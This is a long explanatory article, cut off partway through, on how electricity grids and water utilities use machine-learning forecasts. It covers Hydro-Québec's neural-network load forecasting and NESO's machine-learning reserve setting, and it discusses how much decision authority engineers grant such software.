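# Machine learning in electricity and water supply: forecasts, allocation and the engineers who decide

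## How electricity and water are allotted, and where predictions enter

Electricity and water utilities have to estimate how much customers will use and plan their supply in advance. A large power plant may need hours to start, and a water treatment plant cannot suddenly double its output on a hot afternoon. Utilities have long made these estimates with statistics and experience. Many now use machine learning, which is software that works out relationships from past records instead of following ones a programmer wrote. They mostly use it to predict electricity demand, solar output, river flow into reservoirs or a city's water use. In some places the software also recommends how to respond to the prediction, and in a few it adjusts equipment by itself.

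The harm a wrong prediction can do depends on how long people have to correct it and what backup machinery they have. On a grid, they have very little time.

### Why a grid must balance from second to second

A grid stores very little electricity, in batteries and pumped-water stations, so plants generate most power at the moment customers use it. The load is the amount of power customers are drawing, measured in megawatts (MW).

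The generators in a region's conventional plants turn in step, and their common speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Great Britain. When load exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the spinning machines, so they slow down and frequency falls. When supply exceeds load, frequency rises. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, therefore treats frequency as a basic indicator of the power system's health.

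One October morning, Britain suddenly lost 1,400 MW of power from the cable that connects it to Norway. Ross reported in *UK loses 1.4GW of power in interconnector trip* that frequency fell to 49.59 Hz in two seconds, well below the 49.8 to 50.2 Hz range that the British grid operator aims for. Batteries and other fast sources, which responded sooner than any person could have, restored it within two minutes. In *National Grid*, a written answer to Parliament, the British energy minister, Shanks (2026), attributed another dip, on 2 May 2026, partly to demand rising fast just as net imports by cable fell.

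If frequency falls far enough, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which reduces supply and frequency further. The US Department of Energy's *How it Works* gives the Texas cold spell of February 2021 as its example. Plants failed, frequency dropped, more plants went offline, and the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had to tell utilities to cut customers off in rotation over three days.

### One day on the grid

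Most of the work of avoiding this happens the day before. The timetable of PJM, a grid operator that serves more than 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C., includes a load forecast.

The first decision is which plants to start, and it must be made early because some plants are expensive to start or must run for a long time once they are on. LibreTexts' *Economic Dispatch and Operations of Electric Utilities* notes that utilities schedule nuclear plants weeks or months ahead. For other plants, PJM's market manual (2025) gives a daily timetable. Plant owners must submit offers, and companies that buy power must submit bids, by 11:00 the previous morning. Software then picks the plants for each hour of the next day at the lowest total cost that covers the bids, respects the limits of the power lines and leaves some capacity spare. PJM posts the result before 13:30. Owners may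 revise their offers until 14:15, when a second run begins. This run uses PJM's own updated load forecast, so it can add plants if buyers have bid for less power than PJM expects their customers to use.

The forecast works largely as a check on the market. If the forecast is too low, plants needed the next afternoon are not started. PJM can repeat the run as the forecast changes, but each time fewer plants have enough time to start.

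Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) divides similar work between teams in its control room. NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes a forecasting team that starts weeks ahead and refines its figures until a day before, a strategy team that plans the period from 24 to four hours ahead, and an energy team that handles the last four hours.

Both organisations also hold reserve, which is generating or demand-reducing capacity kept ready in case the forecast is wrong or equipment fails. The amount depends on which failures the grid must survive and how large its forecast errors tend to be. The Department of Energy classifies reserve by speed. Spinning reserve comes from generators that are already running below full output and can raise it within ten minutes. Non-spinning reserve can start within ten minutes, and supplemental reserve takes between ten and thirty.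 On 21 July 2026 PJM called on 2,494 MW of reserve, and 1,829 MW had arrived when the event ended eight minutes later, according to Smoker and Kimmel (2026) in *System Operations Report*. This was close to what PJM expected in that time.

On the day itself, the task becomes dispatch, which means telling power plants, batteries or flexible users how much to produce or consume. PJM's software recalculates the cheapest workable combination from current conditions. According to PJM's public guide, each plant receives a signal every five minutes with the number of megawatts it should produce. The calculation relies on an old principle that IEEE's *Power generation dispatch* calls the equal-lambda criterion. Total cost is lowest when every running plant that can still adjust its output would charge the same for one more megawatt. Otherwise, shifting output from a more expensive plant to a cheaper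 one would save money.

Operators, the people on shift with the authority to run the system, watch over all this and step in when conditions change faster than the plan does. On 5 July 2026, for example, PJM lost about 2,400 MW of solar output in 25 minutes and ran short of reserve.

Load also changes between dispatch signals, and NERC orders the automatic corrections for this by when they act. The inertia of the spinning machines slows any change during roughly the first twelve seconds. Governors, which work much like a car's cruise control, raise or lower each generator's output over the next minute or so. A central system called automatic generation control then takes over for several minutes. In Texas, it adjusts output every four seconds, according to ESIG's *ERCOT Regulation Service*.

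Automatic generation control sounds like artificial intelligence and is nothing of the kind. It works from a formula for what engineers call area control error. Leaving out a small correction for meters, NERC gives it as

ACE = (actual flow − scheduled flow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where the flows are those between an area and its neighbours, with imports counting as negative, and B is a fixed negative number for how much the area must help when frequency strays. In NERC's example an area has agreed to import 300 MW and is in fact importing 310. Frequency stands at 60.01 Hz, and B is −50 MW per tenth of a hertz. The result is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW, so the area should be generating 5 MW more. An engineer can check that by hand.

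### One day in a city's water system

A water utility draws water from a reservoir, a river or a well and sends it to a treatment plant. Operators there add a chemical such as alum to make fine particles clump together, let the clumps settle, then filter and disinfect the water. Pumps push the clean water into the mains and up into storage tanks, often on hills or towers, and gravity carries it from the tanks to the taps. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of large US utilities, lists daily decisions such as which pumps to run, how much alum to add and how high to fill a tank.

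Water use rises in the morning, falls around midday and rises again in the evening. Utilities commonly fill their tanks overnight, when customers use little water and electricity is often cheap, and let the levels fall through the morning. The treatment plant can then run at a nearly steady rate, which suits its filters and chemical treatment. To plan this, the utility needs to forecast the next day's total use and how it will vary through the day. If the forecast is too low, the tanks run down early, and if it is too high, water sits in them too long and the disinfectant fades.

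NERC teaches grid balancing by comparing a grid to a municipal water system, with the water level in the tanks standing for frequency. The two systems differ in how long their stored supply lasts. A city's tanks commonly hold enough water for hours of use, so an operator who notices at ten in the morning that demand is above the forecast can start another pump, watch the level, and change the plan again at noon. The grid's equivalent of the tank is the energy in its spinning machines, which lasts seconds. Grid operators therefore have to pay in advance for reserve to cover errors that a water utility can often correct as they appear.

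The slack in a water system is limited. A burst main or a large fire can empty a tank quickly, and if pressure drops too far, dirty water can seep into the pipes. The water level in a reservoir changes over weeks and seasons. The key forecast for a reservoir is the inflow forecast, an estimate of how much water will enter it over a stated period.

According to a figure cited in the survey, 93% of North American water utilities have a central control system that gathers readings and carries out programmed operations, such as starting a pump when a tank falls to a set level. Forty-nine large utilities answered the survey, before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Only 12 had used some form of AI, and none ran it as a full-scale, permanent part of operations.

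### Learning, optimising and following rules

Most of the forecasting models in use come from supervised learning, which means learning from examples whose answers somebody already knows. Take tomorrow's load. The utility goes back through several years of records and makes a pair for each day. One half of the pair holds what a forecaster could have known the day before: the temperature forecast, the day of the week, the season, whether it was a holiday, and recent load. The other half holds the load that customers then actually drew. A training program gives the first half to the model, compares the model's output with the second half, and adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the gap shrinks. It repeats this over all the pairs, many times. Engineers then test the result on days that they kept out of the training. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Short-Term Electricity-Load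 Forecasting by Deep Learning*, write the finished model as a function:

ŷ(t+h) = f( y(t), y(t−1), …, y(t−n+1), X(t) )

Here ŷ(t+h) is the predicted load h hours ahead, the y terms are the last n load measurements, and X(t) stands for outside factors, chiefly weather and the calendar. The function f can be a simple statistical formula or a large neural network, a model made of many small calculations joined by connections whose strengths are adjusted during training.

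Neural networks suit load forecasting because load does not follow temperature in a straight line. POWER's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Develop Electricity Load Forecasts* shows this with Texas data from 2017. People use power for heating when it is cold and for cooling when it is hot, so a plot of load against temperature is U-shaped. Dong and colleagues trace extensive work on load forecasting to the 1970s and mention neural networks in early studies of short-term forecasting. Researchers were training them on load data by the early 1990s. Interest came early because forecasting errors were expensive. According to a British electricity company's figures from 1984, a 1% cut in forecasting error would save £10 million a year.

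A load model depends on a weather forecast, so errors in the weather forecast carry over into the load forecast. An article in POWER by an executive of a forecasting vendor compares a mild Monday with a hot one and finds that the same temperature error throws the load forecast off much more on the hot day, when every extra degree means more air conditioning. The model also has few examples of the days when a grid is most at risk because, as Wang points out in *Why Your Lights Stay On*, heatwaves, extreme cold and hurricanes seldom appear in the records.

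A forecast is only an input to the optimisation software that chooses plants at PJM. Given a load, a list of costs and a set of limits, the software computes the cheapest schedule that satisfies them. It does not have to be trained on data from past days. If the load forecast is 3% too low, the optimiser will still return a schedule, but for the wrong load. Automatic generation control and the switch that starts a pump at a set tank level follow fixed engineering rules and respond to measurements as they arrive. The part that learned from data is usually the forecast, though some newer systems also apply learning to schedules and control. News reports that "AI runs the grid" tend not to distinguish between forecasting, optimisation and rule-based control.

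### Two measures of error

Utilities usually report the quality of a forecast with one of two averages. Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring whether each was too high or too low. Mean absolute percentage error first divides each miss by the actual load, then averages the percentages. In symbols, for n hours:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |forecast − actual|

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |forecast − actual| / actual

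An invented example with four hours shows how they work.

| Hour | Forecast (MW) | Actual load (MW) | Miss (MW) | Miss (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,200 | 200 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 21,000 | 20,800 | 200 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 23,000 | 1,000 | 4.35 |
| 4 | 21,500 | 21,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | | 350 | about 1.6 |

An error of 1.6% is good by POWER's rule of thumb, which puts next-day errors at 1% to 3%. But neither average shows that the forecast for the third hour, when load is highest, is 1,000 MW too low. The averages also leave out the direction of the error, which matters because a forecast that is too high mostly wastes money, while one that is too low can leave a grid without enough plants running.

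A low average error can hide large misses on individual days. PJM's average hourly forecast error for July 2026 was 1.60%, and 1.77% for the peak hours. Yet on seven days the forecast missed the daily peak by more than 3%, and on four of those days it was too low. On a hot afternoon, when PJM's load is roughly 150,000 MW, a 3% error is 4,500 MW. Smoker and Kimmel attribute all seven misses to weather: heat above the forecast, rain and cool air, and smoke on two days. A better load model would probably have helped little on the days when the temperatures it received were wrong.

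Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a blog post by a consultant who is a severe critic of NESO, calculates that the day-ahead forecast error in Great Britain averaged 800 MW in the first half of 2026, with the largest error reaching 5,500 MW. On 23 June, load ran more than 1,500 MW above the forecast in the late afternoon, and frequency dipped below 49.8 Hz several times that evening. The consultant suspects the forecast error caused the dips, but wind output was also low and the cause has not been established.

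Forecast errors also vary with the season, because load is easier to predict in mild months. Smith and Kimmel (2025), in *System Operations Report*, gave PJM's hourly error for October 2025 as 1.02%, well below the figure for the following July. If a utility installed a new model in August and announced in October that errors had fallen by a third, the drop might mostly reflect the weather, so a fair test runs the old and new models over the same days. Percentage errors can't be calculated for solar output at night, because that would mean dividing by zero. Solar forecasters often divide by the capacity of the panels instead, so their percentages are not comparable with those for load.

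### Four degrees of delegation

A model with a small average error may have a lot of influence or very little, depending on what people let it do. Four arrangements cover most cases.

1. **The model informs.** An operator sees a prediction, such as tomorrow's load, and works out what to do about it.
2. **The model recommends.** The software proposes an action, for example an amount of reserve or a pump schedule, and nothing happens until a person accepts or changes it. This is an advisory system.
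3. **The model acts unless stopped.** The software announces an action and carries it out after a delay if nobody objects.
4. **The model acts within operating limits.** The software changes equipment settings without asking, inside bounds that engineers or regulators have fixed beforehand. People choose the bounds and can switch the software off.

The largest step is from a system that recommends to one that acts unless stopped, because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If an operator is busy with a failed transformer, a recommendation waits, but a schedule set to take effect at midnight goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. The difference can be smaller in practice, because automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may mean that nobody ever overrules an advisory system.

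A forecast that only informs an operator can influence the decision more than it appears to. Shift operators seldom have a second, independent estimate of tomorrow's load to compare with the official one. By the time an error shows that afternoon, the plants that could have covered it may take too long to start.

How much software is allowed to do on its own is a separate question from whether it learns. Automatic generation control, which grids could not work without, has acted within limits for decades using a one-line formula. Engineers can state in advance what that formula will do for any reading of flow and frequency. They mostly have to run tests to find out what a neural network with thousands of numbers set during training will do, which is a reason to ask for more evidence before giving it the same freedom.

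## Hydro-Québec: neural networks that forecast a province's electricity demand

Hydro-Québec, the province's publicly owned power company, runs more than 60 hydropower stations and has used neural networks for its daily load forecast since October 2023. Staff still decide which turbines to run and how much reserve to hold, but they now start mainly from a neural network's forecast.

Nadeau (2025) notes in *Adoption of AI for power systems at Hydro-Québec* that most of the province's power comes from the north, most of its customers live in the south, and its grid is not synchronized with neighbouring grids. Québec's own generators therefore have to keep the grid's frequency stable.

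### Why one degree moves so much power

In 1999 Hydro-Québec had about 3.1 million residential customers, and 70% of them heated with electricity, according to *Le système de prévision de la demande horaire d'électricité* (1999), the company's description of its forecasting system. Load could change by 6,000 MW within 24 hours. The same document estimates that in the winter of 1998–99 a change of 1 °C moved the province's load by 400 MW on average. A change of 1 °C in Montréal moves load by about 100 MW, according to a Hydro-Québec talk summarized by LF Energy (2024), an open-source software group for the power industry. At 400 MW per degree, a weather forecast 3 °C too warm on a January evening makes the load forecast about 1,200 MW too low.

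The effect depends on the season. Hébert-Pinard (2023), in *Analyse de l'impact des variables météorologiques sur la prévision de la demande*, a master's thesis written with help from Hydro-Québec's forecasters, plotted eight years of load against the temperature in Montréal. Load falls as the temperature rises to about 13 °C, stays flat to about 20 °C, then rises less steeply than it fell. The curve is a lopsided version of the U shape found in Texas, and Hydro-Québec's forecasters call it the "banana curve".

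Other weather also affects load. In the winter of 1998–99, cloud could change load by up to 3,000 MW at three in the afternoon, because on clear days the sun warms buildings through their windows. Wind pushes cold air into houses and could add 700 MW. Rain and snow increase losses on the long lines from the north by as much as 1,000 MW. The water in underground pipes gets colder until February, so heating it takes more and more power. Buildings hold heat, so load also depends on the weather of the past several hours.

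Besides the usual recent load and calendar, a load model for Québec therefore needs recent and forecast weather from several parts of the province.

### The older models

Hydro-Québec's older models add these effects together. In outline, the 1999 version was

load = base + cold + precipitation + cloud + sun angle + air leakage + air conditioning + spring + other

Engineers wrote each term as a function, and most of these functions depend on the hour and the type of day. The base term uses the same curve for Tuesday to Friday, a slightly corrected version for Monday, and separate curves for Saturday and Sunday. The "other" term includes the effects of Christmas lights and school holidays.

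The functions contain numbers, or parameters, that software fits to past load. Borie, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Enlsip.jl*, describe the calculation for a model called CM1, which has between 258 and 726 parameters depending on how engineers set it up. The software looks for the parameters x that solve

minimise ½ × Σ rᵢ(x)², subject to constraints on x

where rᵢ is the gap between the model and the actual load in hour i. There are between 468 and 716 constraints. One might, for example, forbid a fit in which a colder night lowers heating demand, even if a few odd days in the data point that way. In 1999 staff repeated the fitting about twice a month.

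An engineer can read such a model term by term and see how many megawatts it assigns to cloud or wind. But the model can only use an effect that somebody has thought of and written a function for. In Innovations of the World's *Hydro Québec*, the company says its older models are usually good but make large errors under certain conditions, and that their many hand-adjusted parameters make them hard to maintain. Remote work, electric cars and the decline of heavy industry have all changed load in ways that no simple physical formula captures.

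### From one substation to the whole province

Thomas reports in *Redefining load forecasting and management* that in 2018 Hydro-Québec tried a simple neural network on a single substation, a site that lowers the voltage of power for local customers. The results compared so well with the older model's that the company started a research project. A spokesperson told Thomas that being early with AI had not been a business priority. The research centre, the grid-control unit, the trading floor and the Montréal AI institute Mila took part. After five years of research, the company began using deep neural networks, which have many layers of calculations, in its operations.

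Hydro-Québec now uses AI for forecasts over three horizons:

- **36 hours.** An up-to-the-minute forecast that covers today and tomorrow.
- **10 to 12 days.** An hourly forecast based on the daily work of the company's meteorologists.
- **42 days.** An hourly forecast based on historically normal weather, because weather forecasts are of little use so far ahead.

The 42-day forecast can estimate the load on an average 10 January but can't predict a cold snap. That is often good enough for planning, because the staff who scheduled maintenance and sales to neighbouring grids one to four weeks ahead in 1999 needed less precision than those running the grid. Hydro-Québec's *Annual Review 2024* says energy traders and system operations planners use the short-term forecasts.

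### How a neural network turns past load into a forecast

Hydro-Québec has been developing its forecasting software since 2019. The software contains two kinds of neural network, temporal convolutional networks and transformers. LF Energy's summary does not give the networks' sizes, so the numbers in the examples here are invented.

Both kinds start from a table with one row per hour and columns for load, temperature, wind, cloud, the hour and the day of the week. Rows for past hours are complete, but rows for future hours have only the calendar and the weather forecast, so the network has to predict the load.

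**A temporal convolutional network** slides small filters along the table. A filter is a short list of weights. At hour t, a filter with three weights calculates

output(t) = g( w₀ × x(t) + w₁ × x(t − d) + w₂ × x(t − 2d) + b )

where x is a column such as temperature, d is the spacing between the hours it reads, b is a constant, and g replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose the temperature was −8 °C two hours ago, −10 °C an hour ago and −13 °C now. With d = 1, b = 0 and weights of −1, 0 and 1, the output is 13 + 0 − 8 = 5. If the air were getting warmer the sum would be negative and the output zero, so this filter detects falling temperatures. Nobody designs it: its weights come out of training.

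A single filter covers only three hours, so the network stacks layers of them and doubles the spacing between inputs at each layer, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each layer takes as input the outputs of the one below. With seven layers of three-weight filters, each output of the top layer depends on 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64) = 255 hours, more than ten days. That includes the same hour a week ago, which is often the best single predictor of load. A final set of weights combines the result with the forecast weather to predict the load for each future hour.

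The function g lets the network learn the banana curve. For a linear model in one of Hébert-Pinard's experiments, researchers had to specify where the curve bends, and they chose 1, 13, 21 and 28 °C. A neural network can learn where the bends are during training. For instance, g(13 − T) is zero above 13 °C and grows by one for every degree below it, and training adjusts the 13 along with the network's other numbers. A network can also learn that cloud matters more on very cold days, an effect that engineers had to write into the older models by hand.

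**A transformer** chooses which past hours to use by comparing them with the hour it has to forecast. It turns every hour into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the hour in question with the key of each other hour to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the values:

attention = softmax( Q × Kᵀ / √m ) × V

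Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, m is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. If three earlier hours score 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values were their loads, of 31,000, 29,000 and 26,000 MW, the weighted average would be about 30,060 MW, close to the load of the hour that matched best. In a real network, the values are lists of learned features, and the network runs many such comparisons in parallel before a last layer produces the forecast.

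Hébert-Pinard reports that Hydro-Québec's forecasters tested both a temporal convolutional network and a type of transformer, with promising results. A convolutional filter always reaches back by the same number of hours, while a transformer's attention can, for example, give most of the weight to last Tuesday's cold evening and almost none to yesterday's mild one.

Guité-Vinet, Blondin Massé and Beaudry (2026), in *A Lightweight Multi-View Approach to Short-Term Load Forecasting*, warn that transformers and other large models can fit noise in the training data and give unstable forecasts, especially when older records stop being relevant. Ghione and Randazzo (2026) find that deep learning is more accurate than conventional statistical models but harder to interpret. If the forecast rises by 800 MW overnight, an operator can more easily work out why with a conventional model.

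The software can also produce a probabilistic forecast, which gives a range of outcomes with their probabilities. In 1999, Hydro-Québec's system already gave operators a second, higher forecast that load had a 20% chance of exceeding.

### The heatwave of 22 May 2024

Hydro-Québec had kept two older models running beside the neural network. On 22 May 2024, during a heatwave, the oldest model forecast the usual fall in load. Load did not fall, as the neural network had predicted, and an operator had to make corrections of 1,500 MW. Thomas takes this account from the company's assessment of its AI.

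Thomas does not give a cause, but it is easy to guess at. In late May, heating has mostly stopped and few people have switched on their air conditioners. A model that has seen few very hot days in May may predict that extra warmth will reduce load.

A correction of 1,500 MW is large. It equals 6.5% of Québec's average load of about 23,000 MW between 2012 and 2019, and probably a larger share of the load in May. But in the winter of 1998–99, the day-ahead forecast was off by more than 1,500 MW in 62 of the 649 hours when load reached 25,000 MW.

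The event shows that the network could handle at least one unusual day on which a model with decades of engineering behind it failed, but one day cannot show how often the network outperforms that model.

Thomas reports no failure by the other older model, so this example doesn't clearly show that neural networks outperformed hand-built models. Hydro-Québec also picked the example after the fact, and a company's account of its success would be less likely to include days when the network did worse.

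Even a full year of unusual days would leave some doubt. If there were ten such days and the network beat the older model on seven, the result could still be due to chance, because a network that was only as good as the older model would win on seven or more about one time in six.

### Average errors over longer periods

A fair comparison would cover at least a full year, give all the models the same weather forecasts and count the large errors. The *Annual Review 2024*, LF Energy's summary and Thomas's article don't give an average error for the network in daily use. The nearest figures come from the 1999 description and from Hébert-Pinard's research models.

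| Model | Period | Weather data | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older models combined, 24 hours ahead | Winter 1998–99 | Forecast | 2.5% |
| Older models combined, 24 hours ahead | Summer 1998–99 | Forecast | 1.6% |
| Research linear model, temperature only | 2017–2019 | Observed | 1.85% |
| Control with fewer weather inputs | 2012–2019 | Observed | 1.69% |
| Research neural network with added weather inputs | 2012–2019 | Observed | 1.32% |

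The research models received the weather that actually occurred, which no forecaster has the day before. Adding humidity, sunshine and wind data from three cities lowered the error from 1.69% to 1.32%, so that improvement came from better inputs. For both reasons, the difference between 2.5% and 1.32% does not show how much neural networks reduced the error.

In one of Hébert-Pinard's experiments, adding a measure of humidity to the linear model lowered its average daily error on new data from 1.85% to 1.76%, but raised its largest daily error from 8.5% to 16.1%. The 16.1% error occurred on 2 July 2018.

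A new model can also reduce the worst errors while barely changing the yearly average. Sylvain Clermont, lead author of a United Nations case study on the system, told Thomas that both kinds of model are fairly accurate on a typical day, and that the company is changing over because its bad days are getting worse and more frequent. If a model has an error of 1.5% on 355 days and 6% on the other ten, cutting the error on those ten days to 2% lowers the yearly average only from 1.62% to 1.51%. Yet whether the grid runs short may depend on the forecasts for those days, as PJM's failed forecast of December 2022 suggests.

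Clermont's case study is in a compendium on digital technology in energy from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2024). According to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, the Canadian case concerns forecasts that help avoid generating too much power and keep the grid in balance.

### What the 95% figure covers

LF Energy reports that deep learning reduced human intervention "in the forecasting process" by 95%. The figure comes from its account of a talk in Brussels on 6 September 2024, *Machine learning for short term demand forecasting on the Quebec power grid* by Zinflou and Dellacherie (2024). By then, the networks had been in daily use for eleven months.

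The summary does not define "intervention", which could mean a forecast that somebody overrode, an hour of staff time, or a parameter an engineer reset by hand. It also does not give the number of interventions before and after, or the period it compares.

People can step in at several points before a forecast is final. In 1999 meteorologists prepared weather forecasts for nine regions at least twice a day, analysts refitted the models, and the system added corrections for public holidays based on earlier years. Operators can also change the finished forecast, as one did in May 2024. It is plausible that a neural network greatly reduces this work, because nobody tunes its parameters one at a time.

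Staff still decide dispatch, reserve and trading with neighbouring grids, which the 95% figure does not cover. In the same summary, LF Energy describes a −40 °C cold spell when the system forecast the jumps in demand and operators then adjusted quickly.

Corrections may also fall for two different reasons. Suppose staff used to correct 200 forecasts a year and now correct ten. If the network has become more accurate, the 190 forecasts they now leave alone will have small errors. If automation bias has set in, some of those forecasts will be badly wrong and nobody will have noticed in time. The number of corrections is the same in both cases, so it has to be reported with the errors of the uncorrected forecasts. Staff who seldom correct forecasts may also get worse at doing so.

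### Running old and new models side by side

Hydro-Québec compares the neural network's forecasts with those of the older models, and staff look into large differences. Suppose the network forecasts 24,000 MW for tomorrow evening and an older model forecasts 22,500 MW. An operator can't tell from the gap which forecast is right, but knows to check the temperature forecast, the calendar and any news of a factory closing while there is still time to change the plan.

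Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same weather forecast. If that forecast is 3 °C too warm, both may underestimate demand by about 1,200 MW, and no alarm will sound.

Two models can also be more accurate together than either is alone. Hydro-Québec found this out in the 1990s. It built a model in 1993 to replace one from 1982, then kept both and used a weighted sum of their forecasts. Their errors were similar in size, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 300 MW when the weather was known, and the correlation between them was only about 0.4. For two such models, the spread of the average is

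σ(average) = σ × √( (1 + ρ) / 2 )

where σ is the spread of each model's errors and ρ is the correlation between them. With 300 MW and 0.4 this gives 251 MW, which matches the improvement of 50 MW that Hydro-Québec reported. Errors above 1,000 MW nearly always shrank noticeably.

Clermont expects Hydro-Québec to stop using the old model once it is confident in the new one. The company would then lose a warning signal, a fallback if the network fails, and a forecast that engineers can examine term by term. A second neural network could replace some of this, but if it learned from the same records, its errors would probably resemble those of the first. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging the two forecasts would give an error spread of 285 MW, a reduction of only 15 MW.

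Keeping the older model costs money and takes attention, because engineers have to go on refitting it. If they neglect it, its forecasts will differ from the network's so often that operators stop checking the differences. Hydro-Québec was still investing in the older model when the network took over. In October 2023, the month of the launch, Borie and colleagues submitted a paper on moving the model's fitting software to a modern programming language. They tested the new version on 90 set-ups of CM1. In 64 of them, the old and new software reached similar solutions that met the company's requirements. The other 26 failed in both versions because of inconsistencies in how the problems were set up, which gives some idea of the upkeep such a model needs.

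### Forecasts for more than 350 substations

In 2026 and 2027, Hydro-Québec plans to improve the current system, work with smart-meter data and build a prototype forecast for renewable energy. From 2028 it intends to forecast load at more than 350 substations and build regional forecasts from them. This would cover a large part of the grid, since the company's experts monitor demand at over 400 substations, according to Hydro-Québec's *Forecasting demand*.

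A forecast for the whole province can be right while two regions are wrong in opposite directions, and the lines into one of them may then carry more power than planners expected. Planners can use substation forecasts to detect these regional differences. Adding the substation forecasts together may also give a good total, because independent errors partly cancel. If each of 350 forecasts were typically off by 3 MW and the errors were independent, the total would typically be off by 3 × √350, or about 56 MW. If a bad weather forecast made all of them wrong by 3 MW in the same direction, the total would be off by 1,050 MW.

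The data will be harder to handle than in the 2018 trial. A spokesperson told Thomas that working with more than four million smart meters is "another ball game". The results will also be harder to check, because an operator can compare two curves for the province before a shift begins, but nobody can compare curves for 350 substations every hour. Software will have to pick out the few forecasts that a person sees.

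## Great Britain: deciding how much backup power to hold

A load forecast gives a grid operator a single figure, and the operator must decide how much reserve to hold in case that figure is wrong. Great Britain's operator, NESO (National Grid ESO until October 2024), has tried machine learning on this decision in a project named Dynamic Reserve Setting, which it ran from 2021 to 2024 with the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy. A separate tool, Quartz Solar, forecasts solar output, whose unpredictability is one reason to hold reserve.

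Holding too much reserve wastes money and can raise emissions if gas plants supply it. If the control room holds too little, an ordinary forecasting error may leave it with no backup power.

### Levels that changed twice a year

NESO needs positive reserve, which adds power when supply falls short, and negative reserve, which cuts output or raises consumption when there is too much power. The British market divides the day into 48 half-hours, and each has its own reserve level.

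Under the older method, staff calculated reserve levels twice a year, when the clocks changed. They drew up lookup tables from three years of past data, and colleagues approved them (ESO, 2024). Until the next clock change, the basic level of positive reserve depended only on the time of day and whether it was a weekday or a weekend. A separate table covered wind. Basic negative reserve was a single figure for every half-hour.

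The wind table made some allowance for the weather. Otherwise, the reserve was the same for a calm Tuesday in November as for a gusty one, although NESO's forecasts are much more likely to be badly wrong on the gusty day.

### Turning a risk into megawatts

An invented example shows what this costs. Suppose that NESO's forecast errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Their spread, or standard deviation σ, is 600 MW on a calm day and 1,000 MW on a windy one. NESO wants enough reserve for 99.7% of half-hours. For a bell curve, that takes

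reserve = 2.75 × σ

| | Calm day | Windy day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of forecast errors | 600 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Reserve that covers 99.7% of half-hours | 1,650 MW | 2,750 MW |
| Risk of a shortfall with a fixed 2,200 MW | about 0.01% | about 1.4% |

A fixed reserve of 2,200 MW is 550 MW more than NESO needs on the calm day. On the windy day, it leaves a shortfall risk of about 1.4%, more than four times the target.

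If half of all days are windy, the fixed level and the changing one both average 2,200 MW, but the fixed level falls short in 0.7% of half-hours and the changing one in 0.3%. A fixed level would have to be about 2,510 MW every day to match that 0.3%. By following the weather, NESO can cut its shortfalls by more than half with the same average reserve, or hold about 310 MW less on average at the same risk. It can't get both benefits in full, so a claimed saving in megawatts is hard to judge unless the risk of a shortfall is reported too.

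Large forecast errors happen more often than a bell curve predicts. Watt-Logic calculated an average day-ahead error of 800 MW for the first half of 2026, which would fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1,000 MW. On that curve, an error of 5,500 MW in one direction would occur about once in 3,000 years, but Britain had one within six months. A grid operator therefore has to estimate the rare large errors from records of what went wrong and when.

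How much risk the target allows also depends on how shortfalls are counted. Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022) built a prototype for the grid operator and, in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, give its risk setting as 1 in 365. The setting applies to half-hours, not to days, so it allows shortfalls in about 48 of the year's 17,520 half-hours. The grid operator counts shortfalls by event, and one event can last for several half-hours, so the two counts don't match. Evans and colleagues left it to the grid operator to adjust the setting.

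### How the model estimates the rare large errors

The prototype learned from records for January 2018 to September 2021. For each half-hour, Evans and colleagues first calculated how much positive reserve would have been enough. They added up the ways in which the system had turned out worse than forecast:

- power stations could raise their output by less than they had declared;
- wind farms produced less than forecast;
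- the cables to other countries brought in less;
- customers used more.

They also added a small correction for the reserve that backs up the grid's fastest automatic services. If power stations had 200 MW less to offer, wind was 500 MW below forecast, imports were as planned and demand was 300 MW higher, the total error was about 1,000 MW. A surplus in one place could offset a deficit in another. Changes caused by the grid operator's own trades with a plant didn't count as errors.

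The model for positive reserve uses nine inputs. Four are the time of day, the weekday, the month and whether it is a bank holiday. The others are national demand a day earlier, the output of small wind farms as a share of their capacity, the change in solar output from one half-hour to the next, the change in forecast wind speed, and how much the forecast wind speed differs between weather stations. The prototype had to finish by 11:00 and cover the 24 hours from 05:00 the next morning, so Evans and colleagues used only data that would be available by 11:00. They trained 24 versions, each to forecast a different number of hours ahead.

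Each version consists of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts half-hours with a series of questions, such as whether small wind farms are running above 25% of capacity and whether it is after four in the afternoon, and assigns each group a value in megawatts. A single tree predicts crudely, so training adds a second that corrects part of the first one's error, then a third, and so on. The prediction is the sum of all the trees' values.

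Trained in the usual way, such a model would predict the typical error, and reserve at that level would run short about half the time. Evans and colleagues wanted the level that the error stays below 99.7% of the time, which is one point on a probabilistic forecast. They got it by changing the penalty that training tries to reduce:

penalty = 0.997 × (error − reserve), if the error is larger than the reserve

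penalty = 0.003 × (reserve − error), if the error is smaller

Being 100 MW short costs 99.7 points, and having 100 MW too much costs 0.3. Training pushes the figure up as long as the points saved on shortfalls exceed the points added on surpluses. It stops where

0.997 × P(short) = 0.003 × P(enough)

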